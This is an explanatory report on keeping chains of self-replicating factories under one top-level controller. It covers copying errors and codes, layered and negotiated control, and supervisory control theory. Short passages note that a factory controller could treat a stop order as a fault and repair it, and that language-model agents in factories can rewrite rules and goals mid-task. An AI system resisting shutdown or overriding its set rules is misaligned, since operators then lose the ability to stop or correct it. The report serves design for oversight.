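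| One machine is altered | Its descendants inherit the alteration | It may build badly, but its products follow the normal broadcast | The alteration can spread to machines below it, but not to others at its level |

When machines get their building instructions by broadcast, an accidental loss of the link stops legitimate production as well as unwanted growth. A wrong broadcast does harm quickly, but one correction reaches every machine. If each machine stores its own instructions, the correction has to reach each one separately, and any machine it misses will keep passing the mistake to the machines it builds.

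### Copying errors over 20 generations

Suppose each machine builds two successors and then retires, so that one machine becomes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, after 20 generations. Suppose also that each copying of the instructions has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an undetected error, and that a machine with such an error can still build.

If every machine loads its instructions from the master, only one copying separates it from the original:

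1,048,576 × 0.000001 ≈ 1 faulty machine

If machines inherit their instructions, 20 copyings separate each final machine from the original, and an error in any of them is enough:

1,048,576 × 20 × 0.000001 ≈ 21 faulty machines

Twenty-one faulty machines in a million is a small share, but under inheritance it rises with every generation. In a plant that replaces each machine with one successor, about one machine in 1,000 would be faulty after 1,000 generations, compared with one in a million with central loading.

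In a hierarchy, the average number of faulty machines depends on the number of levels. If a top master loads 1,024 masters and each of those loads 1,024 machines, the instructions are copied twice to reach each machine, and about two machines will be faulty on average. If each master loaded only two others, the hierarchy would need 20 levels and the average would again be 21. A shallow hierarchy has fewer errors, but one bad master in the two-level example would spoil 1,024 machines.

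The number of faulty machines also varies widely around the average of 21. An inherited error in the last generation affects one machine, while an error in the first affects 524,288, which is half the final population. More than half of all runs would end with four faulty machines or fewer, and about one in eight with none. But in roughly one run in 500, an error would occur in the first ten generations and leave at least 1,024 faulty machines. Those ten generations contain only 2,046 new machines, so comparing each one's copy with the master would take little work and would prevent the largest failures.

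This assumes that a faulty machine copies as accurately and as often as a sound one. An error in the copying program can change both how accurately the machine copies and how often. Suppose an error in the tenth generation raises one machine's error rate, and that of its descendants, from one in a million to one in a hundred. By the twentieth generation there are 1,024 of these descendants. All of them have the original fault, and about 98 also have new ones. At the normal rate, the expected number with new faults would be 0.01.

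The error is worse if it makes the machines multiply faster. If the altered machine and its descendants each build three successors instead of two, there will be 59,049 of them by the twentieth generation, about 5% of the population. Ten generations later there will be 3.5 billion, compared with 1.1 billion normal machines.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) describes cancer as a similar process, in which natural selection among altered cells especially favours alterations that disable DNA repair. He finds that mechanisms for counting generations are vulnerable to the same kind of runaway process. He also mentions a theory that cells evolved to multiply by default, which would not be true of machines. However, a machine that copies its instructions badly can still pass on the fault if it loads the instructions into its successors. If a central controller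 loads them instead, the fault stays in that one machine.

### Checksums and error-correcting codes

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a whole file. The sender attaches it to the instructions, and the receiver recalculates it and compares the two. If they differ, the receiver discards the copy and asks for another. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If damage scrambles a file at random, each value is equally likely, so the new checksum has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the old one.

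The one-in-a-million rate in the example could come from machines that spoil one copy in 1,000 and use a 10-bit checksum, which misses one corruption in 1,024. With a 32-bit checksum, the rate of undetected errors would fall to about one in 4.3 trillion copyings. The inherited version of the example involves about 2.1 million copyings, so only one run in about two million would contain an undetected error. At that rate, random errors are no longer a strong reason to prefer central loading.

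A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the instructions can also calculate a new checksum. A digital signature can reveal such changes, since only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one.

A machine far from its source may be unable to ask for another copy. An error-correcting code adds enough extra bits for the machine to repair the damage itself. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, review several codes for a self-replicating machine on the Moon, including these:

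| Code | How it works | Extra storage | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple repetition | Stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote | 200% | One wrong copy of each bit |
| Hamming (7,4) | Adds 3 check bits to every 4 bits of data | 75% | One wrong bit in each block of 7 |
| Reed–Solomon (255,223) | Adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data | 14% | Up to 16 wrong bytes in each block of 255 |

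If one stored bit in 1,000 is wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, but Ellery and Eiben call the method highly inefficient. In the Hamming code, each check bit covers a different group of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit to flip. If two bits are wrong, the pattern indicates a third, and flipping it adds another error. The Reed–Solomon code handles bursts of errors well, because eight wrong bits in a row affect at most two bytes. Designers can also put one code inside another, as spacecraft engineers do, and reduce the error rate as far as they like if they have enough memory.

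Error-correcting codes give stored instructions some of the stability of an attractor, because the decoder replaces a slightly damaged block with the nearest valid one.

Ellery and Eiben note that the error rate a replicator needs depends on the length of its instructions. They put the copying error rate of human DNA at about one in 100 million. Space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, but for a population of a million replicators Ellery and Eiben would like one in a million billion. At one wrong bit in a billion, each copy of NASA's 272-billion-bit description would contain about 272 errors. At one in a million billion, about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, or some 570 bad copies over 2.1 million copyings. Many of those errors might be harmless, but a designer cannot count on that. It is safer to use both methods, with a code to repair most of the damage and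 a checksum on the whole file to reject any copy that the code failed to repair.

In reply to the hierarchical proposal in *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, Thomas Kwa argued for using error-correcting codes instead. He said that error-correcting computer memory already has an error rate a billion times lower than human DNA, and that better codes could probably bring the expected number of errors below one for all the nanobots that will ever exist. The proposal's author had worried that a large mutation might switch off the checking. Kwa answered that this memory always decodes the raw bits as it reads them, so a mutation cannot skip the check and leave the rest working. The author agreed and now thinks the hierarchy is probably unnecessary.

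The arithmetic supports Kwa on random errors. But a hierarchy, unlike codes, helps an operator change or withdraw the instructions, because the operator has to update only the masters before new machines load the new version.

The author also suggested making the meaning of each byte depend on a checksum of the bytes before it, so that one error turns the rest of the file into nonsense. The Foresight Guidelines, safety rules for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, similarly recommend that any device carrying its own full description encrypt it so that a copying error randomizes the blueprint. The damaged machine could not then build anything, which is usually better than building something slightly wrong.

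### Errors that no code catches

A code can show that a copy matches the master, but not that the master is right. If an engineer enters the wrong diameter for a bearing, every copy will contain the error and still pass the checksum. In the example, central loading would then produce 1,048,576 faulty machines instead of one. In a chain with a single master, each new version therefore needs careful review, and probably a small trial batch before the rest of the machines receive it.

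A code also cannot protect the instructions after a machine has read them. A worn arm can put a part in the wrong place even though every bit in memory is correct. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix's term "physical mutation" for the inherited version of this problem. A construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, with no change to the blueprint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared such a defect to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change in the DNA.

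Living things can also inherit physical structure this way. Freitas and Merkle note that in ciliates, single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs, the orientation of surface structures passes from one cell generation to the next without going through the genes.

In a factory, copying errors might come from a guide rail. If each machine uses its own rails to cut its successors' rails, and each round adds an error of 2 micrometres in the same direction, the rails will be out by 40 micrometres after 20 generations. Broadcasting instructions centrally would not help, because each machine would receive the right instructions and still cut the wrong shape. Measuring the new rails against a standard from outside the chain would reveal the accumulated error, whereas comparing them with the parent's rails would show an error of only 2 micrometres each time.

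### Ellery and Eiben on whether the machines should evolve

Copying errors and physical mutations create differences that machines can pass on, which makes evolution possible. Freitas and Merkle give three conditions for evolution: the machines multiply, their offspring resemble them, and inheritance is sometimes inexact. A self-replicating system meets the first two by design, so preventing evolution requires making copying more exact.

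Freitas and Merkle expect evolvable hardware to develop new capabilities faster than planned machinery, which is a reason to allow evolution, but they regard this as a temptation to resist. Eiben, a computer scientist, has proposed a compromise called EvoSphere, in which the robots' descriptions can recombine freely but a single production centre builds all the bodies. Operators who see unwanted variants can end the evolution by closing the centre, although existing robots will keep working.

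For the Moon, Ellery and Eiben consider central production impractical because it gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-replication. They calculate that a machine with two offspring per generation would lead to about two million machines in 13 generations. They propose instead to suppress evolution in several ways. Each machine would keep perhaps five copies of its instructions, protected by layers of error-correcting code. Its neural networks would have fixed settings, so it could not learn while working. It could receive messages but not send any to other replicators. People would also control some of the scarce materials the machines need.

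Ellery and Eiben acknowledge a problem with the ban on learning. Printed circuits vary slightly, so each machine's neural network needs some fine-tuning after manufacture, which is hard to allow if the network's settings must not change. They are also unsure whether error correction stops evolution or only delays it, because a large enough population will eventually produce an uncorrected error.

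Another approach is to make designs so brittle that nearly any change stops them from replicating. Freitas and Merkle cite Yudkowsky's argument that human engineers tend to produce such designs anyway, since their precise patterns break easily. Evolved designs tend to keep working after some small changes, because evolution reached them through a series of small changes that all worked. A designer taking this approach would avoid evolutionary algorithms, even if the finished replicator is not supposed to evolve.

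Ellery and Eiben also consider letting the machines learn or evolve under guidance, for example with a fitness function, a formula that scores each variant. Engineers have used one to evolve a planetary rover's chassis in software. But Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control this process in self-replicating machines, and they write that "partial control is no control". They think partial control may be more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control.

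Taken literally, this would count against their own plan, which relies on error rates that are low but not zero. A designer can calculate how many inherited changes to expect from copying errors over the life of the chain and set a limit. Nobody can yet do this for guided evolution, where a variant may score well for reasons the engineers did not foresee, so the warning is much stronger there.

The farther away a chain is, the more it must rely on error correction. Ellery points out that error correction would still work on a self-replicating interstellar probe, but withholding centrally supplied materials would not. A factory on Earth can check its instructions against a master copy every day, so there is little reason to let machines inherit them.

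## Arranging the controllers under a single top level

A master copy of the instructions is useful only if some controller has the authority to load it into a machine that has gone wrong. In a chain of many factories, that controller cannot monitor every drill and furnace, so it needs other controllers beneath it. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the 1980 lunar factory team, set out a design for this arrangement in a NASA memorandum, *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982). He called it a "very first approach" and meant only to outline parts of the problem, so he lists what each controller must do but rarely explains how.

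### Factories, fields and mixed fields

The basic unit in this design is a whole factory that starts from soil, like NASA's lunar seed. Its "universal constructor" assembles some of the parts it makes into a duplicate factory nearby. Von Tiesenhausen groups the factories into levels, which he compares to cells, tissues and organs:

| Level | What it contains | What its controllers do |
|---|---|---|
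| I: single factory (a cell) | One complete factory | Run and repair the factory, and look after each replica until it can run itself |
| II: field (a tissue) | Many identical factories with the same product | Set the rate of growth, end it, share out power, correct copying errors |
| III: mixed field (an organ) | Several fields or factories with different products | Balance the supply of parts and coordinate the fields |

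He mentions a fourth level, made up of several mixed fields, but did not design it.

An individual factory's basic task is to keep itself fully working in all foreseeable circumstances, and this normally overrides everything else. That makes sense for a machine on the Moon with no repair crew, but it makes the factory harder to switch off. Unless the designer makes stop orders an explicit exception, the factory's controller could treat a shutdown as a fault and try to repair it.

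The factories in a field work independently and in parallel. They share only a central solar power supply and a system that collects their products. The field's controllers run both, so in principle they could cut off power to a factory that stopped following commands. Von Tiesenhausen does not propose this, and he gives each factory energy storage and backup sources, so a factory might keep running for some time without central power.

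### The autonomous, external and intelligent systems

Each level has an autonomous system for its internal affairs. In a factory, this system holds an exact model of the factory in good order and compares incoming signals with that model. If they differ, it applies an automatic remedy until the fault is gone. The model is fixed for each configuration, and the system has no direct contact with the surroundings. In a completely predictable environment, it could run the factory alone.

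Each level also has an external system that deals with the surroundings. It sorts events into a limited number of standard situations, each with a stored response, and ignores any signal below a set threshold. In an emergency it raises all the other thresholds until it has dealt with the problem. Part of its memory starts empty so that it can learn responses to situations that the autonomous system cannot handle. Ellery and Eiben later wanted to forbid this kind of learning.

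The intelligent system is optional. It is for situations too new for anyone to have stored a response, and it can reason, make judgements and take actions that no one programmed. Von Tiesenhausen allows it only at the highest level of the organization, whether that is a field or a mixed field, because this helps to prevent conflicting actions. If every factory in a field could improvise, two neighbouring factories might start building replicas on the same ground.

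The intelligent system has no access to the autonomous system. It can coordinate and amplify the external system's work, but only within priorities that the external system sets. He argues that the intelligent system should interfere as little as possible with vital activities. The barrier also limits the damage from bad reasoning, since the intelligent system could not rewrite the routines that keep the furnaces and power supply working.

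It is hard to judge how well the barrier would hold, because "coordinating and amplifying" could cover many things. The external system passes important sensor data to the autonomous system, so an intelligent system that influenced which data got through might steer the autonomous system without having access to it. The memorandum is also not quite consistent, since one of its lists includes an option, for special cases, of letting a single factory make its own decisions in unprogrammed situations. That would put judgement at the bottom level as well as the top.

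The closest thing to a top-level controller in this design is the highest-level autonomous system, which can reprogram those below it but is not the most capable part of the design. It works from a fixed model and a master plan, so whoever writes the plan chooses the goals.

### One order down and one fault up

Suppose that a mixed field makes pumps, with casings from one field and motors from another, and the planners want a larger pump. Von Tiesenhausen's lists of functions imply this route for the order:

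1. The mixed field's autonomous system takes in the new plan and reprograms the autonomous system of each field.
2. Each field's autonomous system changes the instructions of its individual factories.
3. Each factory's autonomous system applies the instructions through smaller controllers in its own sections.
4. The mixed field adjusts the flow of casings and motors so that neither piles up.

Now suppose that a furnace in one of the factories overheats. This time the problem travels upwards, but only as far as it needs to:

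1. The controller in the furnace section tries to correct the temperature.
2. If that fails, the factory's autonomous system detects the departure from its model and starts a wider remedy, such as reducing the furnace's power.
3. If the cause lies outside, perhaps dust on a radiator, the factory's external system runs the stored response for dust.
4. If the factory has a bad copy of its instructions, the field level reprograms it.
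5. If no stored response fits, the intelligent system at the highest level works one out and acts through the external system.

The field level can correct a bad copy only if it notices the error. A factory whose model is wrong will compare its signals with that model and may find no fault. Von Tiesenhausen gives every autonomous system a model of whatever it oversees, so the field level can check its factories against its own description of them. Scheduled checks are worth making because a factory may never report the fault.

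The field level also controls how fast the field grows and how many factories it has, and it stops replication when the field reaches its planned production capacity. Von Tiesenhausen suggests that each factory could then dismantle its reproductive machinery and use the parts for production. A factory without a constructor cannot replicate even if it later receives a faulty order to replicate. This protection is not permanent, because he also wants factories to be able to convert production machinery back if the field needs to grow again.

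A related NASA study, *Population Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, analyses a rule that limits how many replicas each factory builds and how many ancestors a replica can have. With both limits set at three, growth ends at 40 factories, as in the NASA plan where each factory builds three replicas. Factories could apply this rule without orders from a higher-level controller, but a copying error in the ancestor count could disable it. A field-level controller does not rely on that count because it counts the factories itself.

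### Keeping the supervisory program in the first factory

The first factory carries the programs for every level and the master plan for the final layout and products. When it replicates, it keeps the supervisory program and passes on only the subordinate ones. A factory that supervises a mixed field can therefore build factories that supervise single fields. Those can build ordinary factories, which can build only other ordinary factories.

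For example, a mixed field might have one overall supervisor and four field supervisors, each in charge of 100 ordinary factories. Only one of the 405 factories would hold the top program. Von Tiesenhausen's rule keeps the ranks unequal however large the population becomes, whereas von Neumann's machines are all equal in rank and parents in the 1980 lunar design hand over command to their replicas. A random copying error in an ordinary factory is very unlikely to produce another supervisor, because the factory never had a supervisory program to copy.

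This arrangement makes the first factory irreplaceable. If an accident destroys it, the others can go on working, but none of them holds the program for coordinating the fields or changing the overall plan. A backup on Earth would solve this, but if the first factory has only lost contact, starting the backup could leave the chain with two supervisors giving different orders. Before contact fails, the designer would need to give the factories a rule for which supervisor to obey.

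Von Tiesenhausen left the role of people almost entirely open. His memorandum ends with questions for further work, including how far people would intervene at each level and in what form. He also asks, "At what points in the management and control systems would the intervention take place?" His design suggests that people could, for example, change the plan at the highest autonomous system, hold the decision to end growth at the field level, or control the central power supply. They would have to build in this access from the beginning, because the autonomous system ignores anything that does not reach it through its own channels.

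### How present factories layer control

Layered control was already familiar in manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal from the early 1970s by an engineer named Merchant for a fully automatic factory. Separate groups of machines would handle tasks such as forming parts, moving materials and carrying out inspections. A hierarchy of computers would control each group, and a larger central computer would oversee all the groups.

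Most modern factories arrange their systems in a similar way, and a standard called ISA-95 gives the layers common names. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a page from an industry body that publishes standards for exchanging factory data, sets out five levels:

| ISA-95 level | What belongs there | Typical timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Days to months |
| 3 | Production management: scheduling, maintenance, quality, stock | Seconds to days |
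| 2 | Controllers that run machines automatically | Fractions of a second |
| 1 | Sensors and actuators | – |
| 0 | The physical process itself | – |

UBTECH's scheduling software at Liuzhou would sit at level 3.

ISA-95 separates layers mainly by what they do and how fast they must do it, while von Tiesenhausen separates them by how many factories they cover. His single factory contains everything from ISA-95 level 0 to most of level 3. His mixed field has no real counterpart in ISA-95, which describes one enterprise. If five companies supply a robot plant, the chain has six business planning systems, and none has authority over the others. A top-level controller for the whole chain therefore requires another layer above all six, established by contract or ownership.

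"Real time" also means something different at each level. According to the OPC Foundation, production managers expect information within a few seconds of an event, while business planners expect it daily or within a few hours after the end of a shift. At Liuzhou's design rate of 48 robots a shift, dozens of faulty robots might leave the line before the planners heard of the problem, if nobody else could stop the line. Planners can reasonably decide how many robots to build, but level 2 or 3 must also be able to halt the line.

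A factory could follow ISA-95 exactly and still have machines that no single person or program can stop, because the standard does not establish who is in charge. Its first part covers the interface between levels 3 and 4 and aims to make connecting the two cheaper and less prone to error, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Control Global's *ISA-95 standard updated to integrate enterprise and manufacturing control systems* reports that the International Society of Automation published a new edition of that part on April 10, 2025.

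Hoffmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *KAPPS*, review the alternatives to this hierarchy, which industry has used for three decades. They attribute its survival to mature tools, predictable behaviour and engineers' ability to verify a design before running it. Its weakness is that engineers write the model in advance and have to change it when something happens that it does not cover. A model written in advance is attractive for a self-replicating chain, since a supervisor can recognize a departure from the plan only if a plan exists. But a chain that keeps adding machines will keep producing situations that its first engineers did not foresee.

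### Machines that negotiate work among themselves

Instead of waiting for a schedule from above, machines can divide the work by bargaining. Bussmann and Schild (2000), in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that DaimlerChrysler developed for making car parts. Each workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own software agent, and the agents hold an auction every time a workpiece needs a machine:

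1. The workpiece's agent sends its list of remaining operations to the machines that could come next.
2. Each machine's agent checks whether it can do the next operation and has room for another workpiece. If so, it bids, giving the length of its queue and the number of operations it can do in a row.
3. The workpiece goes to the machine with the shortest queue. If there is a tie, it goes to the one that can do the most operations.

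The queue includes finished workpieces that are still waiting for a next machine. If they have nowhere to go, the queue fills up and the machine stops bidding. The machines before it then fill up too, and eventually the loader at the start of the line feeds in less material, so the whole line slows down without anyone ordering it. But this would not limit a self-replicating chain for long, because the chain could build more of whatever machine was holding it up.

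Bargaining can also stop the line. Suppose machines A and B are both full, A holds a workpiece that only B can take, and B holds one that only A can take. Each then waits for the other forever. Bussmann and Schild therefore have full machines attach a warning to their bids. A workpiece with no better option can still enter one of these machines, which then temporarily exceeds its limit. Bussmann and Schild proved that, under certain general conditions, this resolves every such deadlock without exceeding the combined limit of all the machines.

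DaimlerChrysler made cylinder heads on a line of this kind for five years. The line performed nearly as well as the simulations had predicted. The company never installed a second one because less flexible equipment gave similar productivity gains for less money.

Bussmann and Schild say a simple auction was enough because one company designs all the agents, so none of them has much reason to bid dishonestly. In an auction between separate companies, a supplier's agent might well exaggerate its capacity so as to win an order.

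Researchers call a broader family of such designs "holonic", from "holon", Arthur Koestler's 1967 word for something that is both a whole and a part. Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux (2020), in *Industry 4.0*, describe a holon as a unit that makes decisions, contains smaller units and belongs to a larger one. The best-known design, PROSA, has separate kinds of holon for products, machines and orders, and a fourth kind that only gives advice. Some designs have no ranks. In others, a higher holon can narrow the choices of a lower one, for instance by ruling out a machine that is due for maintenance.

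The main drawback of decentralised control is that each unit has information about only its own part of the factory. In *ADACOR*, Leitão and Restivo (2005) accept that such a system responds well to breakdowns but cannot guarantee the best use of the whole factory. *Worker Robot Cooperation and Integration into the Manufacturing Workcell* (2024) adds that negotiation can make behaviour harder to predict. *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control* (2014) tests a partial remedy, a supervisor that simulates the consequences of local decisions. In simulations of an assembly cell, the supervisor made decisions less short-sighted, and the cell could still react to disturbances. The most important problem for oversight, which Hoffmann and colleagues point out, is the lack of a central record from which anyone can observe the whole factory.

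Leitão and Restivo tried to combine the two kinds of control. In normal running, supervisors send schedules to the machines, which usually accept them. When a machine breaks down and cannot repair itself, it increases its own autonomy and sends out a signal that weakens with distance, like an insect's scent trail. Nearby machines also become more autonomous and arrange work directly with the orders. When the signal fades, the supervisors take over again. The prototype ran in a partly simulated plant with real lathes, milling machines and robots.

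In ADACOR, machines may reject their supervisors' schedules even in normal running, so the supervisors are not top-level controllers. The machines will probably reject schedules during a breakdown, which could be when an operator most needs them to follow orders. A designer could use this scheme for scheduling but keep stop orders and growth limits outside it, so that no increase in a machine's autonomy affects those orders or limits.

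Derigent and colleagues review several designs that switch between central and local control in this way. In ORCA, local units take over after a disturbance, and there is no mechanism for switching back. Other designs can switch too often or unnecessarily, and researchers have hardly studied the drawbacks. None of the four designs they compare deals with secure communication, so someone might be able to weaken the supervisors by faking a disturbance.

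Hoffmann and colleagues propose a different combination, in which local units make decisions but a central database checks every change of state and rejects any that is physically impossible, such as a part jumping between two places that are not connected. They tried this on a modular conveyor in the laboratory. In a self-replicating chain, the same kind of check could reject any new machine beyond the planned number, provided no machine could start work without an entry in the database.

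### Adding language models to the controllers

Von Tiesenhausen could keep judgement at the top because everything below it ran on stored programs. Engineers are now putting language models, which can improvise, much closer to the machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a manager agent divides a user's request into tasks and operator agents carry them out on individual pieces of equipment. The agents share a chronological log of events, which gives an overseer the central record that purely local control lacks.

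*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a simulated factory with six modules: one model for everything, a coordinator with an agent for each module, and agents that dealt directly with one another. Some of the nine production tasks involved hardware that failed without reporting an error. Agents diagnosed faults under all three arrangements without being programmed to. Central control therefore did not prevent fault diagnosis, at least in a factory this small, so designers are freer to choose an arrangement based on how well it supports oversight.

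Language-model agents also weaken a safeguard that older negotiating systems had. As *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) explains, a conventional agent can choose whether to bid, but the designer fixes the messages, the rules and the objective. A language-model agent can change the rules while it works, for example by proposing a way around a broken tool or renegotiating a goal that no longer seems appropriate. This is useful on a factory floor, but a proof about the original auction, such as the one that rules out deadlocks, may not apply once agents change the rules. It is still unclear how much to leave to these agents and how much to conventional control.

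### The case for a single source of control

Freitas and Merkle prefer a single source of control for artificial replicators, though they concede that local control is more robust and scalable. Their priority is being able to deprive the machines of something they need, and one source of orders is easier to cut off than many.

How several sources share control can matter more than how many there are. Any one of them might command everything, they might all have to cooperate, or each might control only part of the work. Suppose there are three sources, and an intruder has an independent 1% chance of taking over each. If any one source can command the whole chain, the intruder has about a 3% chance of controlling it, compared with 1% for a single source. If all three must agree, the chance is one in a million.

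Breakdowns have the opposite effect. If each source is down 1% of the time, a chain that needs all three will be idle about 3% of the time, while a chain that needs only one will almost never be idle. A designer can use both rules for different orders, requiring every source to agree before the chain builds more machines but letting any one of them stop the work. The chain will then sometimes stop unnecessarily, but this usually does less harm than unnecessary growth.

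Freitas and Merkle also expect replicators to be safer if their instructions are less abstract. A machine ordered to move an arm one nanometre has nothing to interpret, but it would have to interpret nearly everything in an order to produce enough pumps. This counts somewhat against layers, because each layer is there to receive a general order and work out the details. Adding layers therefore gives the machines more room to do something the top level did not intend.

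### Single, layered and distributed control compared

| | What it makes easy | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single controller | Seeing the whole chain, changing the plan everywhere, tracing an order to its source | One fault, bad order or intruder can affect every machine, and local problems wait for a central answer |
| Layered control | Fixing local faults quickly while a few controllers set goals and limits | Orders can change or disappear on the way down, and losing a supervisor leaves everything below it without direction |
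| Distributed control | Adding machines and working around breakdowns | Nobody may see the whole chain, local choices can conflict, and there may be no order that every machine must obey |

Layers are the most practical of the three arrangements for a chain that has to stay under one top-level controller, with negotiation allowed inside the lower layers. The top controller would set the goals and the limit on the number of machines, and the machines could bargain over who does which job. But some orders, such as a stop signal, are better sent straight from the top to every machine. Suppose the top controller commands ten others, each of those commands ten more, and each of these runs ten machines, for 1,000 machines in all. If each link fails to pass on one order in 1,000, an order sent through the layers will miss about three machines on average, and a single failure just below the top will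 cut off 100. A stop signal sent directly crosses only one link, so with equally reliable links it will miss about one machine on average, and no failed supervisor can block it.

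## Testing whether one controller can keep up with a growing chain

A chain can start with one controller firmly in charge and outgrow it within a few years. A designer can look for this with four tests, applied to the size that the chain will reach as well as its present size:

- Capacity: can the controller deal with cases as fast as they arrive?
- Responses: does it have a different remedy for every problem that needs one?
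- Speed: do its orders take effect while they are still correct?
- Failure: what does the chain do when the controller breaks down or goes wrong?

### Enough capacity

Suppose 1,000 machines each report 60 events an hour, such as a finished part, a worn tool or a jam. If local controllers handle 99% of these 60,000 events and send up the rest, the top-level controller receives 600 cases an hour. A person who takes three minutes per case can handle 20 an hour, so the work needs 30 people. One person could keep up only if local controllers sent up no more than 20 of the 60,000 events, or about 0.033%.

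In practice 30 people would be too few, because cases do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest queueing model assumes that one person handles cases that arrive at random and vary widely in length. The average time from a case's arrival to its answer is then:

average time = handling time / (1 − share of the time the person is busy)

Someone who is busy half the time answers in six minutes on average. When they are busy 90% of the time, the average is 30 minutes, and at 99% it is five hours. A controller therefore becomes slow well before it is overwhelmed.

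A controller with capacity for ten times its present load can absorb about 3.3 doublings of that load (log₂10). If load grows in proportion to the number of machines, and that number doubles about every ten months, the spare capacity runs out in under three years. Capacity for a hundred times the load lasts only twice as long. Capacity runs out even faster if the cases the controller handles come from machines interfering with each other. A thousand machines form 499,500 pairs, and doubling the machines roughly quadruples the pairs, so tenfold capacity would last about 1.7 doublings of the number of machines.

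A layer of controllers that settles 90% of the cases it receives would cut the 600 cases to 60, and a second such layer would cut them to 6, which one person can handle. Each of these layers offsets 3.3 doublings in the chain's size, so adding one whenever the chain grows tenfold can keep the load at the top constant. A layer that settles only half its cases offsets a single doubling.

However, layers save labour only if machines fill them, and those machines have faults of their own. If people staff every layer, the lowest needs 30 of them and the next needs three, so the total is no smaller than before. The 90% figure also holds only if problems are local. If a bad version of the building instructions causes one case at every machine, no local controller can settle any of them. The top controller then receives 1,000 cases at once, which is 50 hours of work for one person unless someone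 notices that they all share one cause.

### Enough distinct responses

A controller with time to handle every case may still lack the right remedy for some of them. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early researcher in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), called this limit the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

For a small example, take a robot arm that straightens parts. The parts arrive in any of eight orientations, each an eighth of a turn from the next, but the arm can only turn them by a quarter, a half, three quarters or not at all. It can straighten four of the orientations. Parts in the other four will always end up at least an eighth of a turn out, however well the controller chooses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the general rule:

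V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome. K is the variety that passive buffering removes. If we measure variety in bits, eight orientations are 3 bits and four responses are 2, which leaves 1 bit, or two possible outcomes. To get a single outcome, the designer has to remove that last bit. The designer could add eighth-turns to the arm's responses, or install a shaped chute that lets parts through in only four orientations. With the chute, K is 1 bit and the controller needs no new response.

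Copies of a machine tend to fail in the same ways, so building 1,000 more adds many cases but few new kinds of case. New kinds come from new products, new materials and ageing machines. A chain can therefore pass this test while failing on capacity. It can also fail this test after a design change, even if it hasn't grown.

*The Fragility of Automation* (Moel, 2018) describes a robot factory in Japan where machines did 80–90% of the assembly steps. Moel watched a robot fix a cover to a new robot arm with six screws. It picked a screw from a special carrier that a person had loaded, turned it over and placed it in a fixture, which turned it again. The robot then swapped its pincer for a screwdriver and drove the screw in. Each screw took a couple of minutes, and Moel thought a person could have fitted all six in the time the robot took to fit one.

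According to Moel, a misaligned or defective screw would have stopped the line until a person fixed the problem, because the robot had no programmed response. He predicted this from the design and does not report seeing it happen, and his employer, Veo Robotics, promoted the idea of people and robots working together. But he also quotes Elon Musk on real stoppages at Tesla, where a robot often failed to pick up the fibreglass mats that went on top of battery packs and the line "kept breaking down".

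Rare faults add up in a plant like UBTECH's, where each robot contains more than 2,000 screws. If one screw in 100,000 is defective, about one robot in 50 will have a bad one. At one robot every ten minutes, a bad screw would stop the line roughly every eight hours if no machine could deal with it. Controllers have improved since Moel's visit, and language-model agents have diagnosed faults in a simulated factory without being programmed to. This gives a controller more possible responses, but it can use them only if the reports it receives distinguish one problem from another.

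Summaries remove some of those distinctions. Suppose 100 furnaces should run at 800 °C and one of them reaches 1,000 °C. The average is 802 °C, so a supervisor who receives only the average sees nothing wrong. Adding the highest reading to the summary would reveal the hot furnace, but the supervisor would also need the lowest reading to notice a cold one. Whoever designs the summary therefore decides in advance which faults the supervisor can notice. If the summary has only two values, "normal" and "abnormal", the supervisor can make at most two different responses to it, even with hundreds available. Letting the top controller also inspect the raw readings of a few machines chosen at random is therefore worthwhile, but it is a slow way to find a single fault. At five furnaces an hour, with none checked twice, finding the hot one would take about ten hours on average.

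### What one supervisor can enforce

Counting responses does not show whether they are the right ones. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys supervisory control theory, which gives an exact condition. The theory represents a plant by its states and the events that change them, and considers the order of events but not their timing. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as a breakdown. The specification is the set of event sequences that the designer allows, including every beginning of an allowed sequence.

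A supervisor that enforces exactly this specification exists if and only if the specification is "controllable". This means that when an event that nobody can disable could follow an allowed sequence, the longer sequence must be allowed too. With K for the specification, Σᵤ for the events that the supervisor cannot disable, and L for everything the plant can do, the condition is:

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The supervisor can keep a machine from starting, but once started, the machine may finish at any time. If the buffer has one free slot and both machines start, it may overflow, and no later order can prevent that. Their supervisor therefore subtracts the number of machines at work from the number of free slots and forbids new starts when the result is zero. A limit on the size of a self-replicating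 chain must likewise count machines under construction as well as finished ones.

Every uncontrollable specification has a largest controllable part, though that part may be empty. A supervisor that enforces this part is the least restrictive one that obeys every rule.

A supervisor that observes only some events also needs a condition called observability, which means that two sequences that produce the same observations must never require different decisions about the same event. If a normal furnace and an overheated one send identical reports, the supervisor can't allow the first to start its next batch and forbid the second. A supervisor with a partial view may also have several good policies, with no single one that is least restrictive.

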